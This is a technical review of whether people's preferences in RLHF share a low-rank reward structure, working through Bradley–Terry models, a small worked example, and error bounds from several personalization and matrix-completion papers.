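# Do People's Preferences Share a Low-Rank Reward Structure? The Empirical Evidence

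## What it means for people's rewards to share a low-rank structure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward function*, which scores a response to a prompt higher the more the person likes it. They then train the language model towards responses with high scores. Developers usually pool everyone's choices and fit one reward function, but personalized versions of the method fit a separate one for each person. Few people will answer enough questions to determine a reward function from scratch, so much of the work on personalization assumes that people's rewards have low rank, meaning that each person's reward function is a weighted mix of a few reward functions common to everyone.

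Whether real people fit that description depends on three empirical questions: whether people differ detectably in the data, whether those differences have few dimensions, and whether a low-rank model predicts people's choices better than one shared reward function does. Evidence that people differ doesn't answer the other two questions.

### From comparisons to a reward matrix

Nearly all of this work connects scores to choices through the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. If person *i* has the reward function rᵢ, the chance that this person prefers response y to response y′ on prompt x is

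Pᵢ(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y′) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

A reward difference of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing y, a difference of 2 means 88%, and a difference of −2 means 12%. The formula uses only differences, so adding the same amount to every reward changes no probability, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Comparisons therefore can never reveal the absolute level of anyone's rewards.

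Now give each person a row and each pair of responses a column, and enter the person's reward difference in each cell. The result is a *reward matrix* (some papers use single responses as columns and enter the rewards themselves). Its *rank* is the smallest number of *basis rewards* whose weighted sums reproduce every row. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write the assumption as P = WR. Each row of R is a basis reward, and each row of W holds one person's *user weights*, the numbers that say how much each basis reward counts for that person. For a single person this comes to

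rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(x, y),

where φ₁ to φₖ are the basis rewards. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same formula under other names. It is linear only in the mixing. A basis reward can itself be a neural network of any complexity.

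### A worked example

Suppose two qualities matter, accuracy and brevity, and three people judge four pairs of responses. Ada cares only about accuracy (weights 1, 0), Ben likes accuracy and brevity equally (1, 1), and Cleo likes accuracy but dislikes brevity (1, −1). The first two rows of the table show how far the first response in each pair exceeds the second on each quality, and the other three rows form the reward matrix.

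| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brevity difference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ada | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Every row mixes the same two basis rewards, so the rank is at most 2. It is exactly 2 because Ben's row is not a multiple of Ada's.

The average of the three rows is (2, 1, 0, −1). This is the *shared direction*, the part of the reward that is the same for the whole population, and here it coincides with Ada's row. Subtracting it leaves the *individual deviations*:

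- Ada: (0, 0, 0, 0)
- Ben: (0, 1, 2, 1)
- Cleo: (0, −1, −2, −1)

Ben's deviation is the brevity row and Cleo's is its negative, so the deviations have rank 1, even though the rewards have rank 2. In the model from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026), each person's weights are the sum of a population term and a personal deviation. In the example above, the population term is (1, 0) and the personal deviations are (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Setting all the deviations to zero gives everyone the same reward function, which can be compared with the full model to measure what the deviations add.

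Ben's and Cleo's rows would serve as a basis just as well as accuracy and brevity. Ben's weights would become (1, 0), Cleo's (0, 1) and Ada's (½, ½), and every cell in the matrix would stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both state the general rule that any invertible remixing of the basis leaves all predictions unchanged if the inverse is applied to the weights. The data can therefore determine the *shared subspace* (everything the basis rewards can produce by mixing), each person's reward within it, the average reward and people's deviations from that average, but not the individual basis rewards. A label such as "formality" describes a reward in just one of infinitely many possible bases.

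Restrictions on the weights also affect how many basis rewards a model needs. Bose and colleagues require weights that are non-negative and sum to one, so with a single basis reward everyone would have the same preferences. Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights, so one basis reward can represent both a person who likes a quality and a person who dislikes it. Assuming five basis rewards is therefore a somewhat weaker assumption in Eldagla and colleagues' model.

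### Four claims that do not imply one another

**Rewards are linear in a model's features.** A typical reward model scores a response with a weighted sum of the d internal features that a language model computes for the prompt and response. Liu and colleagues list d as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. If each person has a separate set of 4,096 feature weights, the reward matrix has rank at most 4,096. With 1,000 people this is no restriction, because a matrix with 1,000 rows cannot have a rank above 1,000. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, make the much stronger assumption that a common map compresses the d features into k numbers, with k much smaller than d, and that everyone's reward is linear in those k numbers.

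To say that **people differ** means only that their deviations are not all zero. Barreto and colleagues show why this matters with a pair of responses where 51% of people prefer the first and 49% the second. A system that ignores who is asking can always give the first response and disappoint 49% of people, or alternate and disappoint everyone about half the time. Pair 3 in the three-person example is similar. Ada is indifferent, Ben picks the first response with 88% probability and Cleo picks it with 12%. Always offering the same response matches their choices half the time on average, while choosing for each person separately raises the figure to 75%. On pair 1, all three agree, so choosing separately doesn't help. The fact that people differ doesn't tell us how many dimensions their differences have. If a thousand people each had a quirk that nobody else has, their deviations would have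 a rank near one thousand.

**The differences have few dimensions.** This claim is about the rank of the deviations. Any group of N people fits the formula exactly with N basis rewards, one per person. Individual preferences can therefore be written as combinations of general features in any finite population, so saying this about people is informative only if a small number of features is enough.

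**The same few dimensions serve people not yet seen.** This can fail even when the model fits the training group perfectly, as it did with Ada, Ben and Cleo. Suppose Dan joins the group and cares only about humour, which differs by (1, −1, 0, 1) across the four pairs. That row is at right angles to both the accuracy row and the brevity row, so the best weights for Dan on accuracy and brevity are (0, 0), and the model predicts even odds on every pair however many comparisons Dan supplies. The training group can also be too uniform. If everyone in it were like Ada, the data would never have revealed that brevity matters to anyone. The theorems in this field exclude that case by assuming that people's weights spread over every shared dimension. Barreto and colleagues therefore separate prediction for the raters who supplied the training data from prediction for new users, as do Bose's and Eldagla's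 teams, who call the two groups *seen* and *unseen users*.

### Agreement is low-rank too

If Ben and Cleo had the same weights as Ada, the reward matrix would have three identical rows and a rank of 1. A single basis reward would reproduce it perfectly, and the three would not disagree. The rank is also 1 when people share one reward function and differ only in how consistently they follow it. Liu and colleagues review models of this kind, which multiply the shared reward by a number for each annotator's reliability, so every row is a multiple of the same row. The rank is still 1 if the population consists of two camps with exactly opposite tastes.

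A low-rank model that fits well is therefore weak evidence of structured disagreement, because unanimity would produce the same fit. It is more informative to compare the model with a single shared reward function, or to look at the deviations alone. The distinction also matters for training, because Barreto and colleagues show that when everyone agrees, a model that distinguishes between people cannot lower the best achievable error and will generally need more training examples to reach it.

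### Exact and approximate low rank

A small change to one entry can raise a matrix's exact rank. Changing Ada's last entry from −1 to −0.9 raises the rank of the example from 2 to 3, though nobody's behaviour changes noticeably. For real data, the *spectrum* is therefore more useful than the exact rank. The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into layers of rank 1, and the spectrum lists the sizes of those layers, called singular values, from largest to smallest. The original example has the spectrum 4.24, 3.46, 0. After the change, it is about 4.22, 3.46, 0.07. Discarding the last layer barely changes the matrix, so its rank is approximately 2.

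Deciding how many singular values to count is partly a matter of judgement. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest looking for the elbow, the point after which the values level off. Eldagla and colleagues use an *effective rank*, which raises e to the power of the spectrum's entropy and so gives small singular values little influence. It is 1.99 for the original example. They obtained 3.48 for the directions of eleven named qualities in a reward model's feature space, because several of those directions, including the ones for "safety" and "values", were almost the same.

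The shared direction can dominate a spectrum and hide the differences between people. Suppose Ben's and Cleo's weights on brevity were 0.1 and −0.1 instead of 1 and −1. The spectrum would be 4.24, 0.35, 0, and a single layer would account for more than 99% of the sum of squares, so the population would look one-dimensional. The deviations would still have rank 1 but be a tenth as large. On pair 3, Ben would pick the first response 55% of the time and Cleo 45%. The size of the differences and their number of dimensions are separate properties, but a spectrum computed without first subtracting the average mixes them.

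Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, give a stronger warning that low rank need not reflect a few meaningful genres or tastes. They considered tables in which each entry is a smooth function of hidden traits of the row and the column, such as a viewer and a film. They argued that a large enough table of this kind is close, entry by entry, to a low-rank one, however many traits there are. Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, found that this claim went further than the proof, because the constants in the bound depend on the number of traits. A bound without that dependence holds for narrower classes, including functions of the inner product of the two sets of traits, but the ranks it allows are low only relative to the size of the table. In the simplest case, with 100,000 rows and columns and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound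 guarantees a rank of at most 21,713.

So smoothness alone gives no reason to expect that five or ten dimensions will cover human preferences, and a measured rank that small would be a real finding. It would not show that the dimensions are tastes anyone could name. The rank is also hard to measure, because datasets record choices, not rewards. Even the table of exact choice probabilities for Ada, Ben and Cleo has rank 3, because σ is not linear.

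### Why the assumption is attractive

A low-rank structure is appealing mainly because it leaves fewer numbers to estimate. Park and colleagues compare the counts with and without a common representation. With N people and d features, separate linear reward functions require N × d numbers. With k basis rewards, themselves linear in the features, the count falls to d × k for the basis plus N × k for the weights. For 1,000 people, 4,096 features and five basis rewards, that is 25,480 numbers instead of about 4.1 million. Everyone's comparisons help to estimate the basis, and each person's own comparisons only have to determine five weights.

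This structure reduces data requirements most for new users. With the basis rewards frozen, a new user's weights can be fit by ordinary logistic regression on a few variables. Shenfeld and colleagues say a separate reward model usually requires thousands of comparisons per person, and they report useful personalization from about ten. Weights estimated from so few comparisons remain uncertain, and some methods represent that uncertainty explicitly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), an encoder turns a new user's comparisons into a probability distribution, from which the method derives the weights.

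There is less reason to think the assumption is true than to think it would be useful. Shenfeld and colleagues support it by citing a five-factor model of musical taste. Bose and colleagues take it from collaborative ranking, which infers people's preferences over a large set of items from a few comparisons per person. Neither precedent involves people comparing a language model's responses.

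## Error bounds when the rank assumption holds

We can work out how much the low-rank assumption would help if it held without knowing whether it does. Park and colleagues do this for comparisons like those in RLHF. In their setting, N people each compare n pairs of responses, and a developer wants a separate *policy* (a rule for answering prompts, here a language model) for each person. Their theorems give an upper bound on how much reward a person loses, on average, by getting a policy trained on estimated rewards instead of the best policy for that person's true reward.

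### From choices to a personal policy

The method begins by fitting everything at once. It searches for the k basis rewards and the N sets of user weights that together make the recorded choices most probable, which means maximizing

Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(choice j of person i, given the basis rewards and person i's weights).

The paper calls the map from a response to its k basis rewards a *representation*.

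Because the best fit may be wrong, the method keeps every reward function whose reward differences on the person's own pairs are close to the fitted ones. It scores each candidate policy by its advantage over a reference policy under the least favourable of these reward functions, and picks the policy with the highest score. This caution, called *pessimism*, makes the method less likely to pick a policy that favours responses whose fitted rewards are high only because nobody compared anything like them.

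For a new user, the method fits only the weights and applies the same caution.

### The four assumptions

*Realizability* means that the low-rank assumption holds exactly, that the true basis rewards are among those the method searches, and that no one's vector of weights has a norm above some limit B.

The *diversity* condition concerns the table of true weights, with one column per person and one row per basis reward. It requires the square of the smallest of the table's k singular values to be at least a constant times N/k. Because each person's weights have length at most B, the k squares add up to at most B²N, so the smallest square is at most B²N/k. The condition therefore requires people's weights to spread almost as evenly as possible over the k dimensions. For Ada, Ben and Cleo, the squares are 3 and 2, and N/k is 1.5, so the condition holds. If Ben's and Cleo's weights on brevity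 were 0.1 and −0.1, the second square would fall to 0.02. A population that mostly agrees is close to violating the condition, and if the condition fails, the paper's bound for an individual no longer shrinks as more people join.

*Uniqueness* means that if two representations make nearly the same predictions for a diverse population, one is nearly a rotation of the other. Stretching a representation leaves its predictions unchanged if everyone's weights are adjusted to compensate, so uniqueness can hold only if the search excludes stretched versions. It fails, for example, for a neural network that can double its outputs while everyone's weights halve. Park and colleagues prove that it holds for linear maps with orthonormal rows, provided that the features vary in every direction.

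The last assumption, *uniform concentration*, is that with enough sampled pairs, sample averages fall within 10% of the true averages for all candidate representations at once. The proof applies this assumption to each person's own n comparisons. For linear representations, the paper gives the required number as on the order of d, the number of features. Fewer than d cannot be enough. With 50 comparisons and 100 features, for example, some directions in feature space never appear in a person's data, so a representation that uses one of them looks constant in the sample when it isn't.

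In the linear case, the theorem applies only when everyone has made at least as many comparisons as there are features, which means thousands each for a model with 4,096 features. This is an awkward requirement for a method meant to help people who answer few questions. New users should need only some multiple of k comparisons, because their comparisons aren't used to choose the basis, but the paper states its theorem for them under the same assumption.

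### Two sources of error

Under these assumptions, Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss of person i ≤ C · √( c · [ k κ² L / (η² N n) + (k + log(N/δ)) / (η² n) + λB² ] ).

C is the concentrability coefficient, κ and η depend on the shape of the logistic curve, and c is a constant the paper does not specify. L measures the size of the class of models the method searches and grows roughly with the number of free parameters. The term λB² comes from a technical device in the proof, and λ can be arbitrarily small, so the other two terms are the important ones.

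The term with N × n in the denominator is the error in the basis rewards. The proof starts from a general property of maximum-likelihood fits. With N × n comparisons, the squared error in the predicted choice probabilities, averaged over people, is at most of order L/(Nn). Dividing by the slope of the logistic curve converts this into an error in reward differences and multiplies the bound by κ². This average could still be small if a basis reward that matters to few people were badly estimated. The diversity condition rules this out because it ensures that every dimension carries at least about 1/k of the total weight, but using it multiplies the bound by k.

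The term (k + log(N/δ))/n is the error in one person's weights. Its denominator is only n because other people's comparisons don't help estimate those weights. The log N appears because the guarantee holds for all N people at once.

Theorem 3.2 gives new users the same bound with log(1/δ) in place of log(N/δ). It assumes that the new user has true weights on the existing basis rewards. The theorem doesn't cover Dan, who joined Ada's group caring only about humour, because he has no such weights. Barreto and colleagues derive a separate bound for new raters to accompany their own experiments.

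### What sharing saves

Suppose 1,000 people each make 50 comparisons, the language model supplies 100 features, and the rank is 5. Fitting a separate reward function for each person would mean estimating 100,000 numbers from 50,000 comparisons. With a shared basis, there are only 5,500 numbers to estimate, 500 for the basis and 5 weights for each person.

As a rule of thumb, the squared error of a fit is the number of unknowns divided by the number of observations, times a constant for the noise. If that constant is one, the squared error is 0.11 when the fits share a low-rank structure and 2 when each person is fitted separately. The separate fits are useless because each uses only 50 choices to estimate 100 numbers.

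The 0.11 is the sum of 0.01 for the basis and 0.1 for the weights. Doubling the number of people halves the 0.01 but doesn't change the 0.1, because that is 5 weights divided by each person's 50 comparisons. Only more comparisons per person would reduce the 0.1.

Park and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that, for k above 6 and enough comparisons, every method loses at least a constant times √(k/n) on some problem. The proof uses k/3 prompts with three possible responses each. For every prompt, a person's rewards follow one of two patterns, which are so similar that telling them apart takes many comparisons. The learner has to identify the pattern for all k/3 prompts from one person's choices, and knowing the basis rewards perfectly would not help. With five weights, √(k/n) is 0.32 at 50 comparisons and 0.1 at 500.

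The upper bound is slightly above this level. The theorem multiplies the error in the basis by an extra factor k, which raises it from 0.11 to 5 × 0.11 = 0.55. For linear representations, the guarantee therefore exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √k, a gap the paper leaves for future work. The paper describes the guarantee as near-optimal for general representations because L can be small. It is hard to see how, since the class of models always includes k free weights for each of the N people, so L should be at least of order Nk for any representation.

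A cruder method sorts people into K clusters and fits one reward function per cluster. If everyone in a cluster had the same reward, the reward matrix would have rank at most K. Park and colleagues also prove a bound for this method, but it shrinks only with the fourth root of n, so halving the loss takes 16 times as many comparisons rather than four. They attribute the slower rate mainly to having to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters. The bound also contains a term for differences between members of the same cluster, which more data cannot remove.

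### How large the constants are

Setting the noise constant to one is generous. Where the logistic curve is nearly flat, a large change in reward barely changes anyone's choices, so a tiny error in a probability can conceal a large error in reward. Park and colleagues define κ as one divided by the smallest slope of the curve over all possible reward differences. If every reward lies between −R and R, the differences run from −2R to 2R, and

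κ = 2 + exp(2R) + exp(−2R).

The paper prints the reciprocal of this value for κ, which contradicts its own definition. Since η is that reciprocal, κ and η would cancel under the printed value, and the constant would seem to disappear from the error in the basis. With the defined value, the bound multiplies the error in the basis by κ²/η² = κ⁴ and the error in the weights by 1/η² = κ².

| R | Most one-sided choice possible | κ | Factor on the weights error (κ²) | Factor on the basis error (κ⁴) |
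|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 5.1 | 26 | 669 |
| 1 | 88% | 9.5 | 91 | 8,229 |
| 2 | 98% | 56.6 | 3,205 | 10.3 million |

At R = 1, the basis term is about 4,500 instead of 0.55, and the weights term is about 9 instead of 0.1. The bound is then uninformative, because the squared error in a reward difference cannot exceed 16 when all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Ignoring the logarithms and the unspecified c, each of the 1,000 people would have to make about 226,000 comparisons to bring the basis term below 1. Recruiting more people would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number, each would still have to make about 206,000.

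Actual errors may be far smaller, because the proof treats every comparison as if it fell on the flattest part of the curve. The theorem is better evidence of how the error scales with the number of people and comparisons and with the rank than of how many comparisons to collect.

### From reward errors to worse responses

An error in a reward function does harm only if it changes what the policy writes. Pessimism limits the harm further by choosing the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the reference policy, where the worst case is taken over the set of reward functions that the method keeps. The chosen policy's worst-case advantage is therefore at least that of the best policy. If the true reward function is in the set, the chosen policy's true advantage is at least its worst-case advantage, so the loss cannot exceed the gap between the best policy's true and worst-case advantages.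 That gap depends only on reward errors for responses that the best policy or the reference policy would write.

However, the people in the dataset may have compared responses quite different from those of the best policy and the reference policy. The concentrability coefficient C measures this mismatch. Each candidate reward function has an average error when comparing the best policy's responses with the reference policy's, and a root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. C is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over all candidates. Multiplying the typical error in the data by C gives an upper bound on the loss.

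In one standard case, C is at most the square root of the largest factor by which any response is more common under the best policy than in the data. If that factor is 100, C is at most 10. A squared error of 0.11 corresponds to a typical error of 0.33, so the limit on the loss would be 0.33 with C = 1 and 3.3 with C = 10. The second limit is uninformative if rewards lie between −1 and 1, because a policy can then never lose more than 2. Low rank doesn't make the dataset cover the responses that a better policy would give, but it can lower C because candidate reward functions can differ in fewer ways.

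Park and colleagues' experiment tests little of this. They took the five most active annotators from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, with 5,373 training comparisons each, and measured how well personalized reward models predicted further choices. They left out the pessimistic step. Since five basis rewards can represent any five people exactly, the result could not have shown that human preferences have low rank.

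### Guarantees for two related methods

*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) imposes low rank on a network's parameters instead of on people's rewards. Low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune a model, keeps a d₁ × d₂ parameter matrix fixed and adds the product of a d₁ × k matrix and a k × d₂ matrix. In this method, everyone shares the d₁ × k matrix and each person has their own k × d₂ matrix. Each person therefore has k × d₂ numbers to estimate, not k, and the reward matrix can have a rank far above k.

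They assume that rewards change smoothly with the parameters, that the parameters are bounded and that sample averages concentrate. The true parameter changes need not have rank k, because the bound includes two terms for the misfit. When the rank assumption holds, these terms vanish and the bound has the same two parts as Park and colleagues' bound, one for the shared matrix and one for the personal matrix.

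Diversity is no longer an assumption, but it still affects the bound, which divides the error in the shared matrix by ν, the squared k-th singular value of the true parameter changes divided by N. Liu and colleagues interpret a large ν as a sign of low diversity, because it leaves less variation for dimensions beyond the k-th, whereas Park and colleagues require the corresponding quantity to be large and call that diversity.

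Liu and colleagues describe their data requirements as similar to Park and colleagues', but the two match only when d₂ is 1. With 1,000 people, a 100 × 100 matrix and k = 5, Liu and colleagues' method requires estimating 500,500 numbers. Sharing only halves the count, since separate low-rank adaptations would require a million. At 50 comparisons per person, there would still be about ten unknowns per comparison. They tested the method on the same five annotators.

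Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, get rid of the personal error altogether, at the price of a stronger assumption. They describe each person by known traits, such as age and education, and model the reward as

r(x, s, a) = xᵀ Θ φ(s, a),

where x lists the person's traits, φ(s, a) lists the features of response a to prompt s, and the matrix Θ has exact rank k. Two people with the same traits must then have the same reward function. Nobody has weights of their own to estimate, and a new user need not compare anything.

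With dₓ traits, d_φ features and rank k, the loss is at most on the order of √((dₓ + d_φ)k / n) times a coefficient for coverage, where n is the total number of comparisons. With 20 traits, 100 features, rank 5 and 50,000 comparisons, the ratio under the root is 0.012. Without the rank restriction it would be 0.04. The guarantee covers the average over a population, not each person in it. If the only "trait" is an indicator of who the person is, the model becomes Park and colleagues' linear one. With 1,000 people, it again has 5 × 1,100 parameters, and the ratio returns to 0.11.

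Lee and colleagues also assume that traits, features and parameters are bounded, and that traits and features vary enough together to identify every entry of Θ. Their fitting procedure also has to start near the right answer. They suggest getting the starting point from an unrestricted fit to a large enough sample, but that requires estimating all dₓ × d_φ entries, which the low-rank assumption was meant to avoid.

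They tested the method on data built to satisfy the assumption. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons and true ranks of 1, 3 and 5, it lost less reward than two methods that ignore the rank, though its advantage narrowed as the rank rose. They also tested it on PersonalLLM, a benchmark in which ten reward models score the responses of eight language models. They generated the users' traits at random, built a low-rank Θ and simulated the choices, so this test used no human preferences.

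To justify the low-rank structure, Lee and colleagues cite four works as empirical evidence that variation in human preferences often depends on a few hidden factors. One of the four, by Park and colleagues, assumes the structure. Another, the original paper on low-rank adaptation, is about changes to a network's parameters, not differences between people.

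## How the error grows when the rank assumption fails

If people's rewards lie partly outside the span of k basis rewards, a rank-k model makes an additional error that more data cannot remove. This error is small enough for the model to be useful when the singular values of the reward matrix fall quickly, but if they fall slowly, it can be large enough that giving everyone the same reward function works better.

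### What a rank-k model leaves out

The Eckart–Young theorem, from 1936, describes how closely a matrix of rank k can match a given matrix. The best match keeps the k largest layers of the singular value decomposition and drops the rest. The squared differences that remain, summed over all cells, equal

sₖ₊₁² + sₖ₊₂² + sₖ₊₃² + …,

where sⱼ is the j-th singular value. This sum is the *approximation error*. It would remain even if everyone answered infinitely many questions.

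For Ada, Ben and Cleo, the squared singular values are 18 and 12. The best rank-1 model assigns Ada's row to all three people and leaves a total error of 12, with 6 each for Ben and Cleo and none for Ada. The theorem guarantees that this total is the smallest possible for a rank-1 model, but it doesn't guarantee that the largest individual error is as small as possible.

### Weighing misfit against noise

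Take again the 1,000 people who each make 50 comparisons, with 100 features per response. Let each row of the matrix hold one person's individual deviation, and scale the matrix so that the squared deviations average 1 per person. Giving everyone the shared reward ignores all the deviations, so its error is 1. (Estimating the shared reward adds only 0.002.)

A rank-k model of the deviations has two sources of error. Its approximation error is the sum of the squared singular values beyond the k-th. Its estimation error is about k(d + N)/(Nn), the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons, which is 0.022 per dimension, or 0.11 for five dimensions. The table shows the total error for three populations that differ in how the squared singular values fall with position j.

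| Squared singular values | Missed at rank 5 | Total error at rank 5 | Best rank | Total error at best rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall as 1/j² | 0.10 | 0.21 | 5 | 0.21 |
| Fall as 1/j | 0.56 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Flat | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0 | 1.00 |

An extra dimension is worth including only if it carries more than 0.022 of the total. In the 1/j case, the eighth dimension carries 0.024 and the ninth 0.021, so the best rank is 8. In the flat case, every dimension carries 0.01, so the shared reward beats any low-rank model.

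All three populations have a true rank of 100. The rank that predicts best depends on the dataset as well as on the people. With 100 comparisons per person instead of 50, it would rise from 8 to 17 in the 1/j case and from 5 to 7 in the 1/j² case. People may therefore differ in more than five ways even if five basis rewards predict best in some dataset.

Recruiting more people would hardly change the best rank, because nearly all of the 0.022 comes from estimating each person's own weights. With enough comparisons per person, however, a model of fixed rank does worse than fitting each person separately. Separate fits have an error of about 100/n, where n is the number of comparisons per person. This drops below the rank-5 model's error at around 170 comparisons per person in the 1/j case and 900 in the 1/j² case.

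The rank that is best on average can also be bad for a minority. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people have deviations of squared length 1 in a direction that matters to nobody else. That direction accounts for 0.02 of the total, just too little to justify another dimension. Leaving the direction out lowers the average error, but those 20 people get no benefit from personalization.

These figures assume a noise constant of one. For Bradley–Terry choices the constant is at least 4, because the slope of the logistic curve never exceeds one quarter. With a constant of 4, five dimensions add 0.44 to the error, and the rank-5 model in the 1/j case has a total error of 1.00, no better than the shared reward. The best rank falls to 2 in both the 1/j and the 1/j² case.

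Adding the two errors is a heuristic that assumes the fit finds the k most important directions despite the noise, and that the missed part doesn't disturb the estimates. The second assumption is wrong because the missed part acts as extra noise. If the noise in each observation has variance 1, a missed part of 0.56 raises the variance to 1.56, and the estimation error at rank 5 rises from 0.11 to about 0.17.

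### Theorems for nearly low-rank matrices

Negahban and Wainwright (2010), in *Restricted strong convexity and weighted matrix completion*, proved a rigorous version of the trade-off. They considered a table of numbers, such as viewers' ratings of films, of which we see only a random sample of cells, with noise. Their method doesn't fix a rank. It minimizes the squared error on the observed cells plus λ times the sum of the singular values, a penalty that pushes small singular values to zero. Their Theorem 2 holds for every r at once:

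E² ≤ c · α · λ · ( √r · E + sᵣ₊₁ + sᵣ₊₂ + … ).

E² is the total squared error, c is a constant, and α limits how far any single cell can stand out. λ is roughly √(D log D / M), where M is the number of observed cells and D is the average of the row and column counts. The term with √r is the estimation error, and the term with the remaining singular values is the approximation error.

Since r is free, its best value can grow with the data. For a matrix of exact rank r, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/M. If we know only that the singular values add up to at most ρ, it falls as ρ/√M, so halving it takes about four times as many observations instead of twice as many. Negahban and Wainwright also proved that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. Permanent error therefore comes from fixing the rank. A model that adds dimensions as data accumulate avoids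 it, but learns more slowly.

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on ρ. If a rank-5 matrix has total size 1, its singular values add up to at most 2.2. At the same total size, the sum is 4.1 in the 1/j² case, 8.2 in the 1/j case and 10 in the flat case. By this measure, the 1/j population is much closer to having no structure than to having rank 5.

The limit α excludes tables with most of their content in a few cells. A table that is zero except in one cell has rank 1, yet a random sample will probably miss that cell. In preference data, such a table would describe a person who reacts strongly to one response and has no other opinions. The theorem also assumes that the observations are noisy numbers, which carry more information than choices.

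### Methods that fall back to separate fits

Another way to guard against misfit is to give each person a full set of feature weights and merely pull them towards a low-rank fit. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, do this by minimizing

Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(θᵢ) + λ · ‖θᵢ − Bzᵢ‖ ],

where Lᵢ(θᵢ) measures how badly the weights θᵢ fit person i's data, B holds k shared directions and zᵢ says how much each direction counts for that person.

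Because the penalty uses the distance and not its square, it can move an estimate only by a limited amount. In the simplest case, there is one number to estimate per person. If λ is 0.3 and the shared estimate is 0.4, a separate estimate of 0.5 moves all the way to 0.4, because the gap is less than 0.3, but a separate estimate of 2 moves only to 1.7. So people who fit the shared structure get exactly the shared estimate, and people who don't stay close to their own.

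Suppose everyone's true weights lie within a distance δ of a k-dimensional subspace, with k small. Up to logarithmic factors, the error in each person's weights is then at most of the order of

min{ √(d/(Nn)) + √(1/n) + δ, √(d/n) }.

The first expression is the error of a low-rank fit, in which δ does not shrink with more data. The second is the error of a separate fit, which applies when it is smaller than the first. Duan and Wang prove a matching lower bound.

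They simulated 30 people with 200 observations and 50 features each, and moved everyone's weights further and further from a three-dimensional subspace. The plain low-rank fit quickly got worse, while their method never did worse than separate fits. They also used smartphone sensor data from 30 volunteers to distinguish sitting from other activities. The error rate on test cases was 1.95% for separate models, 3.48% for a pooled model, 1.30% for a plain low-rank fit and 0.80% for a low-rank fit with individual corrections. A pooled model with individual corrections reached 1.12%, so on these data, adding corrections to the pooled model helped slightly more than adding shared dimensions.

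Duan and Wang leave open what happens to their low-rank method when a few people are unlike everyone else. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, Gu and Feng, 2023) allows a share ε of people to be arbitrary outliers. Everyone else may have their own k-dimensional subspace, as long as the sine of its largest angle to a central subspace is at most h.

One of their two methods starts by fitting each person separately and shortening unusually long weight vectors, so that no outlier dominates. A singular value decomposition of these vectors supplies k shared directions. The method then fits each person's weights on those directions, and finally refits the full set of feature weights with an unsquared penalty like Duan and Wang's. If people's weight vectors have a length of about 1, the error is at most of the order of

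min{ √(dk/(Nn)) + √(k/n) + h + √(εk), √(d/n) }.

According to the lower bound, no method can avoid the term h. The outlier term is probably too pessimistic, since the lower bound has the much smaller εk/√n instead. Even so, the outlier term can cancel the whole benefit of sharing. With 1,000 people, 500 comparisons each, 100 features, k = 5 and h = 0, an outlier share of 2% raises the first expression to 0.45, the same as the error of separate fits. Outliers whose own data follow a linear model still get the separate-fit error.

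Both guarantees require a lot of data per person. For choices, Tian and colleagues require n to be at least a constant times k(d + log N), or about 535 in the example if the constant is one. Duan and Wang's low-rank theorem has extra logarithms, which raise the figure to about 36,000. For numerical observations, Tian and colleagues' other method needs only roughly k + log N per person, but then it is not guaranteed to do at least as well as separate fits.

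With 50 comparisons per person, that guarantee would be of little use anyway. Separate fits then have an error of 2, twice that of the shared reward, so the shared reward is the better fallback. Duan and Wang's simplest method, which pulls everyone's weights towards one common set, is better suited to such a dataset, though its theorem also assumes far more than 50 comparisons.

Tian and colleagues also show how to estimate k by counting how many singular values of the separate fits exceed a threshold. If h is small enough and the other assumptions hold, the count is correct with high probability. With 500 comparisons per person and the threshold from their experiments, a direction has to carry about 5% of the total to be counted. The method would find three dimensions in the 1/j² and 1/j populations and none in the flat one, although all three have a true rank of 100.

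### A bound for preference comparisons

For choices between responses, Liu and colleagues allow for misfit in their bound for shared low-rank adaptation, where the low-rank matrix holds parameter changes, not rewards. Writing A for the two estimation errors, the bound is

loss of person i ≤ c · √( A + (1/ν) · √(T/N) + bᵢ ).

T is the sum of the squared singular values beyond the k-th, and ν is the k-th squared singular value divided by N. The personal term bᵢ is the squared distance between person i's true parameters and their best rank-k approximation. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the average of bᵢ over all N people equals T/N.

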